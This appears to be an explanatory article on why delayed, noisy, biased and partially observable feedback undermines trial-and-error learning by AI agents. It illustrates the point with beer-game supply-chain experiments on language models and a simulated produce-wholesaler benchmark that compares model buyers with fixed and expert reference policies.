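# When Feedback Misleads: Delay, Noise and Hidden Causes as Limits on Trial and Error by AI Agents

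## How trial and error works and what it needs from feedback

Trial and error means pursuing a goal by acting, observing the result and using it to choose the next attempt, without predicting beforehand what any attempt will do. AI agents, which are programs that act in an environment instead of only answering questions, depend on it heavily. For example, a coding agent edits a program, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again until the tests pass. Feedback is whatever the environment returns after an action, such as a test result, a sales record, a search tool's answer or a score.

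The alternative is planning. A planner works out what an action would lead to before taking it, so it needs a world model, which is anything that predicts what state will follow from a given state and action. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961), an early survey of the field, describes a device that predicts the likely result of an action in a given situation, so that a machine can evaluate imaginary situations as well as real ones. Retrying needs no such device. An agent that cannot foresee any route to its goal may still find one by chance, provided it can tell when it has arrived. More generally, Minsky argues that if a problem comes with a systematic way of checking proposed solutions, a blind search through all the possibilities will eventually find any solution that exists. But such a search can be impractically long. He put the number of move choices in a full search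 of checkers at about 10^40 and of chess at about 10^120.

Retrying can therefore replace planning only where successes are not too rare and checking is easy and reliable. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) observe in *CEO-BENCH* that the tasks language-model agents have become proficient at, such as fixing a reported software fault, have a clear goal, require only a short series of actions and give quick feedback. In other tasks, results may arrive weeks late, vary by chance, be wrong, or depend on something the agent cannot see. One response is to retry more. Another is to use a world model, on the view that no number of retries will be enough. The right response depends on which of these problems the feedback has.

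### The arithmetic of retrying

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. An agent that gets a task right 5% of the time has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 tries. At p = 1%, the chance over 60 tries is only 45%, and the agent needs 299 tries to reach 95%.

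How long those 60 attempts take depends on the environment. If each result takes a minute, they take an hour. If each result takes three weeks and every attempt must wait for the last one to finish, the same agent needs 180 weeks, or about three and a half years. Running the attempts in parallel would cut the wait to three weeks, but that requires 60 copies of the environment. A coding agent can have 60 copies of a program, but a company has only one set of customers and may not survive 59 failed attempts.

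The formula also assumes that the tries are independent. An agent that misreads the task the same way every time gains little from its sixtieth attempt. If the agent learns from its failures, p rises as it goes. Minsky pointed out that knowing which of two attempts was better gives no improvement over exhaustive search unless the agent can also pick new attempts that resemble the good ones. Even then the search can stall, because on hard problems a small change often makes either no difference to the score or a very large one. He called this pattern the "Mesa Phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. An agent making small changes where the score stays the same wanders without learning anything.

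The formula gives only the chance that at least one try succeeds. The agent must also be able to identify a successful try, and most of the trouble comes from this further requirement.

### Four conditions and the faults that break them

Trial and error works only when the result of an action arrives before the next decision, repeats when the action repeats, reflects progress toward the real goal, and has causes the agent can observe.

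Delay disrupts trial and error when the agent must make another decision before it has seen the effect of its last one. A person under an unfamiliar shower turns the tap towards hot, feels no change and turns it further. The water then comes out scalding, because both turns responded to water that was already in the pipe. Delay also makes it harder to tell which decision caused a result. If an agent decides every week and results take three weeks, newer decisions are already in force when each result arrives.

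Noisy feedback varies by chance when the same action repeats, but it is right on average. Suppose a café puts up a new sign on a Tuesday and sells a fifth more coffee than on Monday. If its sales often swing by a fifth from one day to the next, the owner needs several weeks with the sign and several without it to learn whether it works. More tries are the right remedy for noise because the chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so 100 repeats cut it to a tenth. But when the world is also changing, averaging over many tries makes the learner slow to adapt. In the simple learning rule that Minsky analysed, each reward moves the probability p of a response to qp + (1 − q), where q lies between 0 and 1. A small q lets the learner adapt quickly, while a q near 1 smooths away the noise but learns slowly. At q = 0.95, an old result still has half its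 original weight after about 14 further trials, which helps with averaging but can mislead the café owner if customers changed their minds ten trials ago.

Misleading feedback is wrong in a consistent direction, so repeating the measurement doesn't correct it. A dieter whose bathroom scale reads three kilos light will stop three kilos above the target weight, even after checking the scale thirty times.

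Repeating a test can filter out random errors in its feedback, but not errors caused by a fixed blind spot. Suppose the agent with p = 5% uses a test that accepts every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Each try then produces accepted correct work with probability 0.05 and a false pass, meaning accepted wrong work, with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Only about 51% of accepted work is correct, so an agent that stops at its first accepted attempt ends up with correct work about half the time. Allowing it 600 tries instead of 60 barely changes this. If the test errs randomly and independently on each run, requiring two passes raises the correct share to about 95%. If it has a fixed blind spot, the second run gives the same result as the first and the share stays at 51%. The agent cannot tell from a single pass which kind of test it has.

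Under partial observability, the agent sees only symptoms of the state that determines its results. For example, drought and soggy roots both make a houseplant drop its leaves, so an owner who responds by watering it more may kill it, even if watering saved the last one. This problem can look like noise because the same action gives different results on different days, but averaging handles it badly. If water helps dry plants and harms soaked ones, its average effect may be close to zero, which doesn't show the owner whether to water either kind.

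### Rewards, policies and hidden states

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from interaction, has standard terms for trial and error. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the reward as the feedback signal that an agent may perceive after an action, and the agent's goal as learning a policy, or rule of behaviour, that maximises the expected sum of rewards. More loosely, a policy is any rule, learned or written, that maps what an agent has seen to what it does next.

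The basic model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each state and action. The agent may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent doesn't know its state. It receives an observation, and a function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

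Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce partial observability with a robot in an office building whose wheels slip and whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. A robot that reacts only to its latest observation does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Some randomness in its choices helps a little by stopping it from circling forever, but it needs memory to act well.

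What it should remember is a belief state: the probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states, given everything observed so far. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the idea with four squares in a row, of which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that would run off the end stays put. The agent starts on one of the three ordinary squares, each equally likely, and moves east. Before it looks, the probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It looks and does not see the goal, which rules out the third square, and scaling up what remains gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again with no goal in sight, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. Two uninformative-looking observations have told the agent that it is probably at the far end and should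 turn round. In general the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b),

where the sum runs over all states s, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. A correctly computed belief state holds everything in the agent's history that bears on where it is now.

This calculation uses T, which is a world model, and Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a complete and correct one. The reliance on T is the simplest argument that agents need a model to deal with hidden causes, but it is not proof. Pignatelli and colleagues define a policy in a POMDP as a mapping from whole histories of actions, rewards and observations to actions, and this definition does not require the agent to compute a belief. A trained policy with a memory might learn "two moves east and no goal, so go back" without representing the squares.

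### Credit assignment

When one result follows many decisions, even an agent that sees everything has difficulty working out which decisions caused it. A chess player, for example, learns only at the end whether it won or lost. Minsky asked of such a game, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" This has since been known as the credit-assignment problem. Pignatelli and colleagues consider it central to using reinforcement learning in the real world, because most decision problems take a long time to complete and return feedback late, with little indication of which actions caused it.

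The obvious way to assign credit is to divide it equally among the decisions in a task, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth. Minsky allowed that this works where the decisions are nearly independent of one another, but he thought the resulting problem-solving ability correspondingly weak. In a small example from the survey by Pignatelli and colleagues, an agent makes a choice in each state on its way, but the first choice alone determines whether it reaches the reward. Equal shares would strengthen the later choices, which had no effect on the outcome, as much as the first.

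Minsky also quoted Allen Newell, another pioneer of the field, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" for a whole game holds enough information to permit any learning in the time available. A result with three possible outcomes carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, which has to guide learning about every move. Newell proposed dividing the problem into subgoals and reinforcing each one as the player reaches it, so that a single game yields many results.

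The clearest early failure was a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to learn to write programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after each success made those instructions more likely to appear again in the same positions. The feedback was accurate, immediate and repeatable, and the program did learn to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Later changes brought it up to slightly worse than chance. Minsky attributed the failure to rewarding instructions one at a time, even though a working program succeeds because groups of instructions work together.

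### Kind and wicked environments

Psychologists studying when people can trust their intuitions made a similar division. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) builds on Hogarth's 2001 distinction between kind environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes to the right actions or judgements, and wicked ones, where it is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth's example of a wicked environment was an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid before symptoms developed. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid and was invariably right, which seemed to confirm his method, but he was causing the disease by carrying it on his hands from one patient to the next.

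The 2015 paper bases the distinction between kind and wicked environments on how well the setting where someone learns matches the setting where they apply the lesson. A hiring manager who takes on only candidates with high test scores never finds out how the others would have done. If the new hires also get excellent mentors, their good performance makes the test look more accurate than it is. Hogarth and colleagues call an environment kind if the mismatch comes only from random error, even though heavy noise can make prediction harder there than in some wicked environments. They warn that a larger sample may not help if the mismatch is partly systematic. They also list the "hot stove" effect, in which people who learn by trying drop an option after a bad first result and so never collect the evidence that would correct them. When feedback is noisy, that first result may be bad only by chance.

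Their scheme has no separate place for delay and concerns human judgement, so it applies only partly to AI agents. Its practical advice, that sometimes the environment needs repair rather than the learner, does apply to them. Hogarth and Soyer had found that people who used a simulation to experience the outcomes of a chance process one after another gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong.

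Each of the following cases isolates one fault or shows how several combine. They run from an ordering game with slow deliveries, through simulated businesses, to formal results on whether success over long horizons requires a world model. One of the simulated businesses is the wholesaler in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), which loses orders weeks after making short deliveries.

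## The beer game: ordering stock when deliveries take weeks

The beer distribution game is a classroom simulation of a supply chain. It grew out of Jay Forrester's work at MIT on how delays cause swings in companies' orders and stocks. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, each business orders from the next one up the chain, and the factory brews. Every week each player decides how many cases to order. Players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

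Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave the game to language models. In their version, an order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the shipment takes two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs 1.00. Customers who can't get beer wait for it and never leave, unlike those of the simulated wholesaler in Bansal and colleagues' study. Customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that, and nothing else outside the supply chain changes. Every number a player sees is correct, but the feedback is late, and for the three players above the retailer it is also incomplete.

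### One jump in demand, two buyers

A single buyer with a reliable supplier shows the effect of delay alone. Suppose orders take four weeks to arrive. The buyer sells 4 cases a week, has 4 due in each of the next four weeks and keeps no spare stock. In week 1 demand rises to 8 cases a week. Anything the buyer orders now arrives in week 5, so for four weeks the buyer receives 4 fewer cases than customers want, and the total shortfall reaches 16 cases whatever the buyer does.

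The first buyer orders each week's demand plus the whole current shortfall. The second does the same but subtracts the extra cases already on order. Negative stock in the table means cases owed to customers.

| Week | First buyer's order | First buyer's stock | Second buyer's order | Second buyer's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −4 | 12 | −4 |
| 2 | 16 | −8 | 12 | −8 |
| 3 | 20 | −12 | 12 | −12 |
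| 4 | 24 | −16 | 12 | −16 |
| 5 | 20 | −12 | 8 | −12 |
| 6 | 12 | −4 | 8 | −8 |
| 7 | 0 | 8 | 8 | −4 |
| 8 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 8 | 0 |

After four weeks the first buyer has ordered 40 extra cases (4 + 8 + 12 + 16) when 16 were needed. This is double counting, because the 4 cases missing in week 1 are still missing in weeks 2, 3 and 4, and the buyer orders them four times. The second buyer orders 4 extra cases a week, for a total of 16. At the game's prices, the first buyer has paid 150 by week 15 and the second 64.

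After ordering nothing from week 7 to week 14, the first buyer runs short again and owes customers 24 cases by week 18. The buyer then over-orders once more and holds 64 spare cases by week 24. Each swing is larger than the last, although demand has been steady since week 1.

All the feedback is accurate, but the first buyer connects it to the wrong decisions. In weeks 2 to 4, the shortage worsens after every increase in the order, which looks like evidence that the increases were too small. In weeks 8 to 10, stock piles up while the buyer orders nothing. The second buyer avoids this mistake with a very small world model, which contains only the fact that cases already ordered will arrive.

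Trial and error could still work if the buyer waited for each changed order to arrive before adjusting again. But that allows only about six adjustments in a 25-week game, and the shortage costs money throughout each wait. The buyer would also need part of the second buyer's model, because knowing to wait four weeks means knowing the delivery time, the most important fact about the environment.

Stock managers use a general version of the second buyer's arithmetic, called the order-up-to or base-stock rule, which appears later as a benchmark for AI agents. The manager sets a target that covers expected demand over the delivery time plus one ordering period. Each order is the target minus the inventory position, which is stock on hand plus cases on order minus cases owed.

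### How people play

John Sterman's 1989 paper *Modeling Managerial Behavior* is the classic experiment with human players. His teams' costs averaged about ten times those of a good ordering rule. To find out why, he fitted the players' orders to a formula:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × cases on order),

with negative orders set to zero. Here α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and β is the weight the player gives to cases already on order. The first buyer above has α = 1 and β = 0, and the second has α = 1 and β = 1. Sterman's players averaged roughly a quarter for α and a third for β, so they largely ignored what they had already ordered. If the first buyer had counted a third of the extra cases on order, the four-week total would have been about 29 extra cases, still nearly twice what was needed.

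Each of Sterman's teams played one game, so his data don't show whether practice helps. Wu and Katok tested this in *Learning, Communication, and the Bullwhip Effect* (2006). Hands-on experience alone did not make a chain's orders steadier. Orders became significantly steadier only when experienced players could also work out a strategy together.

In Long and colleagues' comparison group of students, eleven teams had total costs between 696 and 8,785 over 20 weeks. The researchers excluded a twelfth team, which had run up 208,920.

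### Why orders swing more up the chain

One player's orders are the next player's demand, so an overreaction by the retailer looks like a real surge to the wholesaler. The wholesaler overreacts in turn, and by the time the change in orders reaches the factory, it can be many times larger than the original change in customer demand. Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect.

It doesn't by itself prove that players ignore goods on order. Long and colleagues analyse a simplified chain in which everyone follows the order-up-to rule, counts every case on order and updates a forecast from past orders. They prove that after k stages the variance of orders is at least Γ^k times the variance of customer demand, where

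Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ).

θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers, and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order. With a two-week delivery time θ is normally 3. A slow forecast with λ = 0.1 gives Γ of about 1.7, or roughly an eightfold rise in variance over four stages. A jumpy one with λ = 0.5 gives Γ = 7, or about 2,400-fold over four stages. Careful bookkeeping therefore removes only one cause of the swings. To show that a player neglects goods on order, a researcher has to estimate β or something like it.

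### Language models as players

Jiang, Hong and colleagues made such an estimate in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026). Language models from two families played all four roles. The basic models were DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Each set-up ran 32 times, with 20 weeks per run. Customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 cases, with no jump. In teams of a single model, order variance rose along the chain by 74% to 82%.

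The researchers then fitted a version of Sterman's formula. A player who properly counts goods on order reduces the next order as much for a case in transit as for a case on the shelf. In every condition, both GPT-5 and the basic models reduced it less for cases in transit. Jiang and colleagues report that the gap is statistically significant but not how large it is, so the study doesn't show whether the models do better or worse than Sterman's one third.

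A fixed formula that averages recent demand and subtracts incoming shipments showed no significant sign of either fault. The formula accounts for the delay by design, but a far more capable language model without that step still made the error.

In the same experiment, a single reasoning model placed upstream among basic models lowered its own costs but raised the total for the chain. It reasoned better than the basic models, but it still worked from orders that its neighbours had already distorted.

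*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating delay from other difficulties. It tested five models on the beer game and on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders once for a single period and throws away whatever is left. The newsvendor learns the result after every order, though the result depends partly on chance. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite was the only model that did not lean towards ordering the average demand, a common human error. In the beer game, it had the highest costs of the five and the strongest amplification, with upstream orders varying 19 and 29 times as much as downstream ones in the two ratios reported. The beer game also adds other players, so delay may not explain the whole difference.

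Some models nevertheless had lower average costs than people. In Long and colleagues' 20-week game, GPT-5 mini averaged 2,142 and a small Qwen model 728, against 3,207 for the student teams. (The paper calls the Qwen model Qwen-3 4B in its text but Qwen2.5 3B in its cost table.) However, a few very costly games raised the human average, and the median team spent 1,735, less than GPT-5 mini's average. The Qwen result is more impressive, since only one student team did better. Older models did much worse than people, with GPT-4o mini averaging 7,093 and Llama 3.3 70B averaging 11,743.

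### The same game, different results

A model's results can also vary a lot from one game to the next, which an average doesn't show. Long and colleagues ran each model through 30 games of 25 weeks, with identical demand in each game. GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst game. Its standard deviation was 45% of its mean, compared with 52% for Llama 4 Maverick and 26% for Qwen.

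The spread was small for the retailer and grew at each stage up the chain. It also grew over time, because an unusual order in week 5 changes the player's stock and backlog in week 10. Even when customer demand stayed at 4 cases every week, the orders diverged.

If this variation came only from randomness in how a model generates answers, taking many answers and choosing the most common one should remove it. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, and the spread between runs did not shrink. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering rule and repeat the same errors, such as overreacting to backlogs and neglecting goods on order. A second possible reason, based on their mathematics, is that the chain amplifies the remaining randomness unless voting removes nearly all of it.

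Voting is a weak test of trial and error, though, because none of the 100 answers draws on a result. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test. Its agent played only the retailer for 25 weeks, while the other three players followed fixed rules. With Reflexion, the agent records its past failures and consults them before acting again. Using DeepSeek-V3, this method had a cost of 51,000, twice the 25,400 of the same model simply reasoning step by step. Using GPT-4.1, it did modestly better than step-by-step reasoning, with a cost of 46,200 against 53,600. Self-Refine, in which the agent criticises and revises its own answer, also did worse than step-by-step reasoning with DeepSeek-V3 and better with GPT-4.1.

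The main results give one cost for each method, with no measure of spread. Given how much Long and colleagues' runs varied, the smaller GPT-4.1 difference could be due to chance. At the least, lessons from past failures did not help reliably. An agent that blames a shortage on the wrong week will record the wrong lesson.

### Sharing information and rewording the task

Long and colleagues also varied the information the models had, how much they could spend and how the prompt described their goal. The table shows average total costs over 20 weeks.

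| Model | Unaided | Customer demand shared | Spending capped | Goal reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,758 |
| Qwen | 728 | 678 | 708 | 1,236 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | 3,956 |

Showing every player the current customer demand helped all four models. A longer demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone.

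Replacing "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs nearly halved GPT-4o mini's costs. Long and colleagues describe the effect on the advanced models as negligible, but in their own figures GPT-5 mini's costs rose by 22% and Qwen's by 70%.

Long and colleagues found that showing players stock levels or goods on order brought little benefit and often worsened the bullwhip effect. But when Jiang and colleagues let every player see everyone's stock and backlog, order variance fell in all four single-model teams, and total cost fell by between 9% (GPT-4.1) and 27% (GPT-5). Jiang and colleagues used random, steady demand, while Long and colleagues' demand jumped once. Jiang and colleagues also told the models with shared information to use it to make "globally optimal decisions", and this instruction may account for some of the improvement.

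Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found much weaker effects. They repeated an earlier human experiment on sharing stock data, using eleven non-reasoning models, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini showed the expected benefit. The studies disagree partly because Zhang and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01. Three of Jiang and colleagues' four teams would have missed that threshold, with p-values between 0.018 and 0.044 in a rank-based test. The threshold can't explain the results for DeepSeek-V3, which passed easily in one study and failed in the other. The instructions probably matter there, since Zhang and colleagues adapted the text given to human participants and limited answers to 300 words. They also found that upstream players could destabilise the chain even when downstream players used the shared data sensibly. The evidence on people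 is mixed too, as only one of two recent repeats of the human experiment found a significant benefit.

Sharing data can also steady orders for the wrong reason. In Zhao and colleagues' test, it cut Qwen-2.5's amplification from 13.8 to 4.5 in one comparison and from 23.1 to 10.7 in another. GPT-4o's amplification fell almost to zero, but only because the model had started copying its partners' orders.

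Even where sharing information reduced the damage, it did not correct the original error. Jiang and colleagues' models could see the whole chain's stock, but they still gave too little weight to goods on order and did not learn to allow for the delay.

### Spending limits and training

A spending limit helps even when the player doesn't understand the delay. Long and colleagues capped each player's total spending at twice total customer demand, which blocks panic orders. Over 25 weeks, this cut the Qwen model's average cost by 22% and its worst result by 45%. But setting the cap requires a rough estimate of total demand, and a cap set too low would stop a player from responding to a real surge.

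Training had a larger effect. The researchers trained the Qwen model on many simulated games with random demand, using a form of reinforcement learning that compares several games at a time. Training made an order more likely if it led to lower costs than the same player's orders in the same week of the other games. In the standard test, where demand jumps from 4 to 8, a 25-week game cost the trained model 952 on average, down from 1,585. Its worst run cost 1,353 instead of 2,847, and the standard deviation fell from 26% of the mean to 13%. Even the best untrained model had therefore been paying about two-thirds more than it needed to.

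Of four credit-assignment schemes, the best scored each order by the costs its own player ran up from that week onwards. Giving every order in a game the same score did worse. Training a separate model for each role, on that role's costs alone, left the supply chain worse off than no training. The decisive difference seems to be that the successful version trained one shared model on all four positions. Long and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the lack of system-wide cost information, but the successful version also scored players on their own costs.

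Training is also trial and error, but it is spread over many complete games instead of the weeks of one game. More attempts can therefore overcome delay, but the learner needs a simulator it can restart easily and a score that counts later costs. A company has neither unless someone builds the simulator, which is itself a world model.

Those conditions aren't always enough. Jiang and colleagues also trained players with two other reinforcement-learning methods, rewarding each stage for its own profit, and both groups still amplified orders and neglected goods on order. Long and colleagues did not measure how much weight their trained model gives to goods on order, so it may have learned either to count them or to follow a cautious habit that suits this game but would fail if deliveries took six weeks.

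## Two simulated businesses where mistakes show up weeks later

Unlike customers in the beer game, real customers often leave without saying anything. Bansal and colleagues built their wholesale simulator, SMB Bench, around this problem. A language model does the buying for a produce wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurant and catering accounts, which order ahead at fixed prices.

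Each simulated morning, the model starts a new conversation containing its instructions, a status summary and the notebook it has kept on earlier days. It can make up to 60 tool calls to search the business records, read suppliers' quotes, order cases and edit the notebook. Fixed rules then determine what happens during the rest of the day. The score is the change in the value of the business over the quarter. Unsold stock counts as an asset until it sells or spoils, and a final charge for lost customers keeps the model from raising its score by neglecting customers in the last weeks.

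### How the damage is delayed

The sales log records what shoppers bought, which is less than they wanted whenever a shelf ran empty. Statisticians call such data censored. Suppose a shop restocks its lettuce each morning to the number it sold the day before. It can't sell more than it stocks, so its stock can fall but never rise. After a day with only 80 buyers, the shop stocks 80 heads. If 100 buyers come the next day, it sells 80 and turns the rest away. The log makes 80 look like the right amount, and another month of the same records wouldn't correct the error.

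A careful buyer can still estimate demand when an item runs out, because the records also show how long each shelf stood empty. A simple method is to multiply the day's sales by 16, the number of opening hours, and divide by the number of hours the item was in stock. If the shop sold 9,000 grams of a vegetable in 8 hours and had none for the other 8, demand was probably about 18,000 grams. This method assumes that shoppers arrive evenly through the day, and it doesn't work when the shelf was empty all day, because there are no sales to scale up.

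Short deliveries to the six accounts cause damage more slowly. If the wholesaler lacks goods for an order, it can buy them at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. The model turns this option on in advance, for each account and product, with a setting called shortfall cover. Without cover, the wholesaler delivers short and pays the customer 5% of the value of the missing goods.

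Delivering short saves money on the day but can lose more in later orders. Suppose a restaurant orders $1,000 of produce a day, a tenth of it is missing, and the missing $100 of goods would have cost $70 wholesale. Covering the gap costs about $178, a loss of $78, while delivering short costs $5. Delivering short therefore saves $73 a day, or about $1,530 over three weeks. But in the simulator, three weeks of 10% shortfalls can cost two-thirds of an account's volume. At these prices, the lost orders would have brought in about $200 a day in gross profit, which wipes out the saving within eight days. Ordering enough from the wholesale suppliers would have avoided both the loss from covering the gap and the lost orders.

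Emergency purchases also use up the cash needed for wholesale orders, so a buyer who relies on them has less money for tomorrow's stock and is more likely to run short again. When the cash runs out, the emergency purchases stop and the accounts get short deliveries anyway.

### Matched quarters and reference policies

Profit alone wouldn't show whether a model had learned from these consequences. A buyer might switch on cover in week six in response to shrinking orders, or because it had simply become more cautious. Bansal and colleagues therefore ran each of six businesses under three conditions. The accounts react to short deliveries in customer-loss quarters but not in normal quarters. In supplier-shock quarters, the cheapest supplier is also late and cancels more often from day 21.

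A model can't tell on the first day which of the three kinds of quarter it is in, because everything the buyer can see is identical. If its behaviour changes in the customer-loss quarters but not in the normal quarters of the same business, the consequences probably caused the change. Researchers can also return to any morning, change an order and rerun the rest of the quarter with the same random events.

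For comparison, Bansal and colleagues ran three reference policies that use no language model. One of them, the Fixed Buying Rule, bases its orders on the last 14 days of sales (corrected for empty shelves), booked orders, stock on hand and goods in transit. It orders enough from the cheapest supplier to cover the accounts' orders, the delivery time and another day and a half. It keeps no notes, never changes, and buys locally only when the local price is within 5% of the contract price. It is essentially the beer game's base-stock rule with a correction for censored demand.

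The Scripted Expert Buyer also uses only information available to a model, but follows the practices of experienced wholesalers. It combines orders to save on delivery fees, protects all six accounts from the first day and keeps enough stock to last until the next delivery. The Perfect-Foresight Solver replans every day with full knowledge of the future.

### Three models beat the fixed rule

Sixteen models each ran all 18 combinations of business and condition three times. Five of the 864 runs failed for technical reasons, leaving 859. The table shows average profit per quarter in dollars for the reference policies and some of the models. "Changed" quarters are the customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters together.

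| Buyer | All quarters | Normal | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect-Foresight Solver | +16,923 | | |
| Scripted Expert Buyer | +10,795 | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | +7,749 | +10,145 | +6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | +7,703 | +9,346 | +6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | +7,275 | +12,545 | +4,640 |
| Fixed Buying Rule | +6,412 | +10,051 | +4,592 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +5,404 | +10,331 | +2,941 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +907 | +9,401 | −3,340 |
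| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −3,036 | +7,745 | −8,426 |
| Grok 4.7 | −4,722 | +5,711 | −9,939 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −8,667 | −117 | −12,942 |

Only Astra, Carbon and Fable 5.2 beat the fixed rule on average, and none beat it in every run. All sixteen trailed the scripted expert by more than $3,000 a quarter. Fable 5.2's lead over the rule in changed quarters is small enough to be due to chance.

The last two columns show the effect of delay more clearly than the ranking does. Fifteen of the sixteen models made money in normal quarters, and eleven lost money in changed ones, although the businesses and the first mornings were the same. Changed quarters are harder for everyone, but the fixed rule earned only about $5,500 less in them, while Claude Opus 5.5 earned about $12,700 less and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about $16,200 less. These models can run a wholesaler competently as long as their mistakes have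 no lasting effect on customers or suppliers.

### Forecasting demand and then ordering less

Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models in detail, over 485 runs. All nine bought 5% to 42% less produce by weight than the fixed rule, and the runs that bought less tended to earn less. A buyer misled by censored sales would buy less, but so would one short of cash or afraid of spoilage.

In 136 cases a model had written its own numerical estimate of demand for a product in its notebook. In 107 of them (79%), it then stocked less than 60% of that estimate. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row and planned a modest increase. But it kept ordering far less than suppliers offered, and broccoli ran out on nine of the next ten days. In such cases the model had already recognized that the sales log was misleading, so the log can't fully explain the understocking.

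Ordering below a forecast can be sensible when goods spoil, so the researchers tested whether it was here. They took 50 cases in which Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written, after a week of frequent shortages, that a product needed more stock. The models had raised their orders in only 8. When the researchers replayed the episodes from all 50 cases with the orders the notes called for, the quarter's result improved by between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales, a large gain for a business whose reference buyer has a net margin of about 3%. The replays are the study's strongest causal evidence because each changed only the orders and kept the same random events. They cover only two models, and only cases where the models had already written down the right idea.

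### Noticing lost customers

Accounts reacted to short deliveries in 323 of the 485 quarters. Bansal and colleagues searched the models' notes and reasoning in those quarters for statements linking falling orders to the model's own earlier shortfalls. They found such statements in 69 of the 323 quarters (21%). In 12 of those 69 quarters, or just 4% of the 323, the model also extended cover to all six accounts within three mornings of writing the note.

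The figure of 12 in 323 understates what some models achieved, because a buyer that protects every account from the start has nothing to discover and no reason to write such a note. In customer-loss quarters, Gemini 4 Argon had full cover by day 14 and Astra had 93.5%. The written record is also incomplete because most commercial providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning. In 91 cases where Sol or Astra had explained in its notebook why it held back an order, the provider's summary left out the reason.

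Models that started without cover were slow to act on what they noticed, and the delay hurt their businesses. Grok 4.7 wrote down the connection in 26 runs but never acted on it within three days, while orders from its unprotected accounts fell by more than 80%. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the falling orders to outside demand, and it did not switch on cover until day 71. The next section examines this gap between diagnosis and action in an environment built to measure it.

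Waiting for proof of harm fails here because the harm takes weeks to build up. After finding none in eight days of history, Grok decided in another note that cover would "remain off until demand destruction is observed". It reached the same conclusion in the normal quarter, where it was true, and in the matched customer-loss quarter, where unprotected accounts eventually shrank to between 11% and 20% of their full volume. Its notes on the last day still listed the customers' sensitivity as unverified.

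A Gemini 4 Argon run did better by comparing customers side by side. On day 2 the model gave cover to two accounts and left the other four without it. By day 10 the four had roughly halved their orders and the two with cover had not, so the model covered the four that morning as well. This is still trial and error, but it produced an answer in about a week. Trying one policy on all six accounts and then another would have taken much longer, and orders might have fallen in between for some unrelated reason.

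The matched quarters gave the strictest test of whether models adapt. For each model, the researchers compared how much shortfall cover rose between day 14 and day 88 in customer-loss quarters with how much it rose in normal quarters. Claude Fable 5.1 raised cover by 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters, but this isn't evidence of learning, because it raised cover by 26 points in normal quarters, where there was nothing to learn. The extra rise in customer-loss quarters was not reliably above zero for any of the nine models, and it averaged 1.5 points across them. Adding six more models didn't change the result.

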